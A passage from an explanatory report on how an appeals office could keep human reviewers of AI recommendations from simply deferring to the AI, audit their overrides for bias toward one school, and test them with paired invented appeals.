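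Asking for reasons only when reviewers disagree with the AI would also make agreement the easy option. Kentucky's judges seem to have followed advice partly because it protected them from blame, and avoiding a form would give reviewers another reason to agree. The office could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the reviewer agreed.

Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that organisations review overrides for signs of bias. A small office may need several years of overrides to do this. If honest overrides are equally likely to help either group, all 4 overrides in a year would help Northgate one year in 16, so that result could easily be luck. The chance of all 12 overrides in three years helping Northgate is only one in 4,096. The auditor should compare reviewers with one another as well as add up their decisions, because a gap can arise when strict and lenient reviewers see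 different applicants, as with the two judges.

The office could test its reviewers without waiting three years. It could give them invented appeals, identical except that half name Northgate and half name another school, and check whether they uphold the same share of each. No real applicant would lose a place because of the test, and it could run before the reviewers handled their first real appeal.
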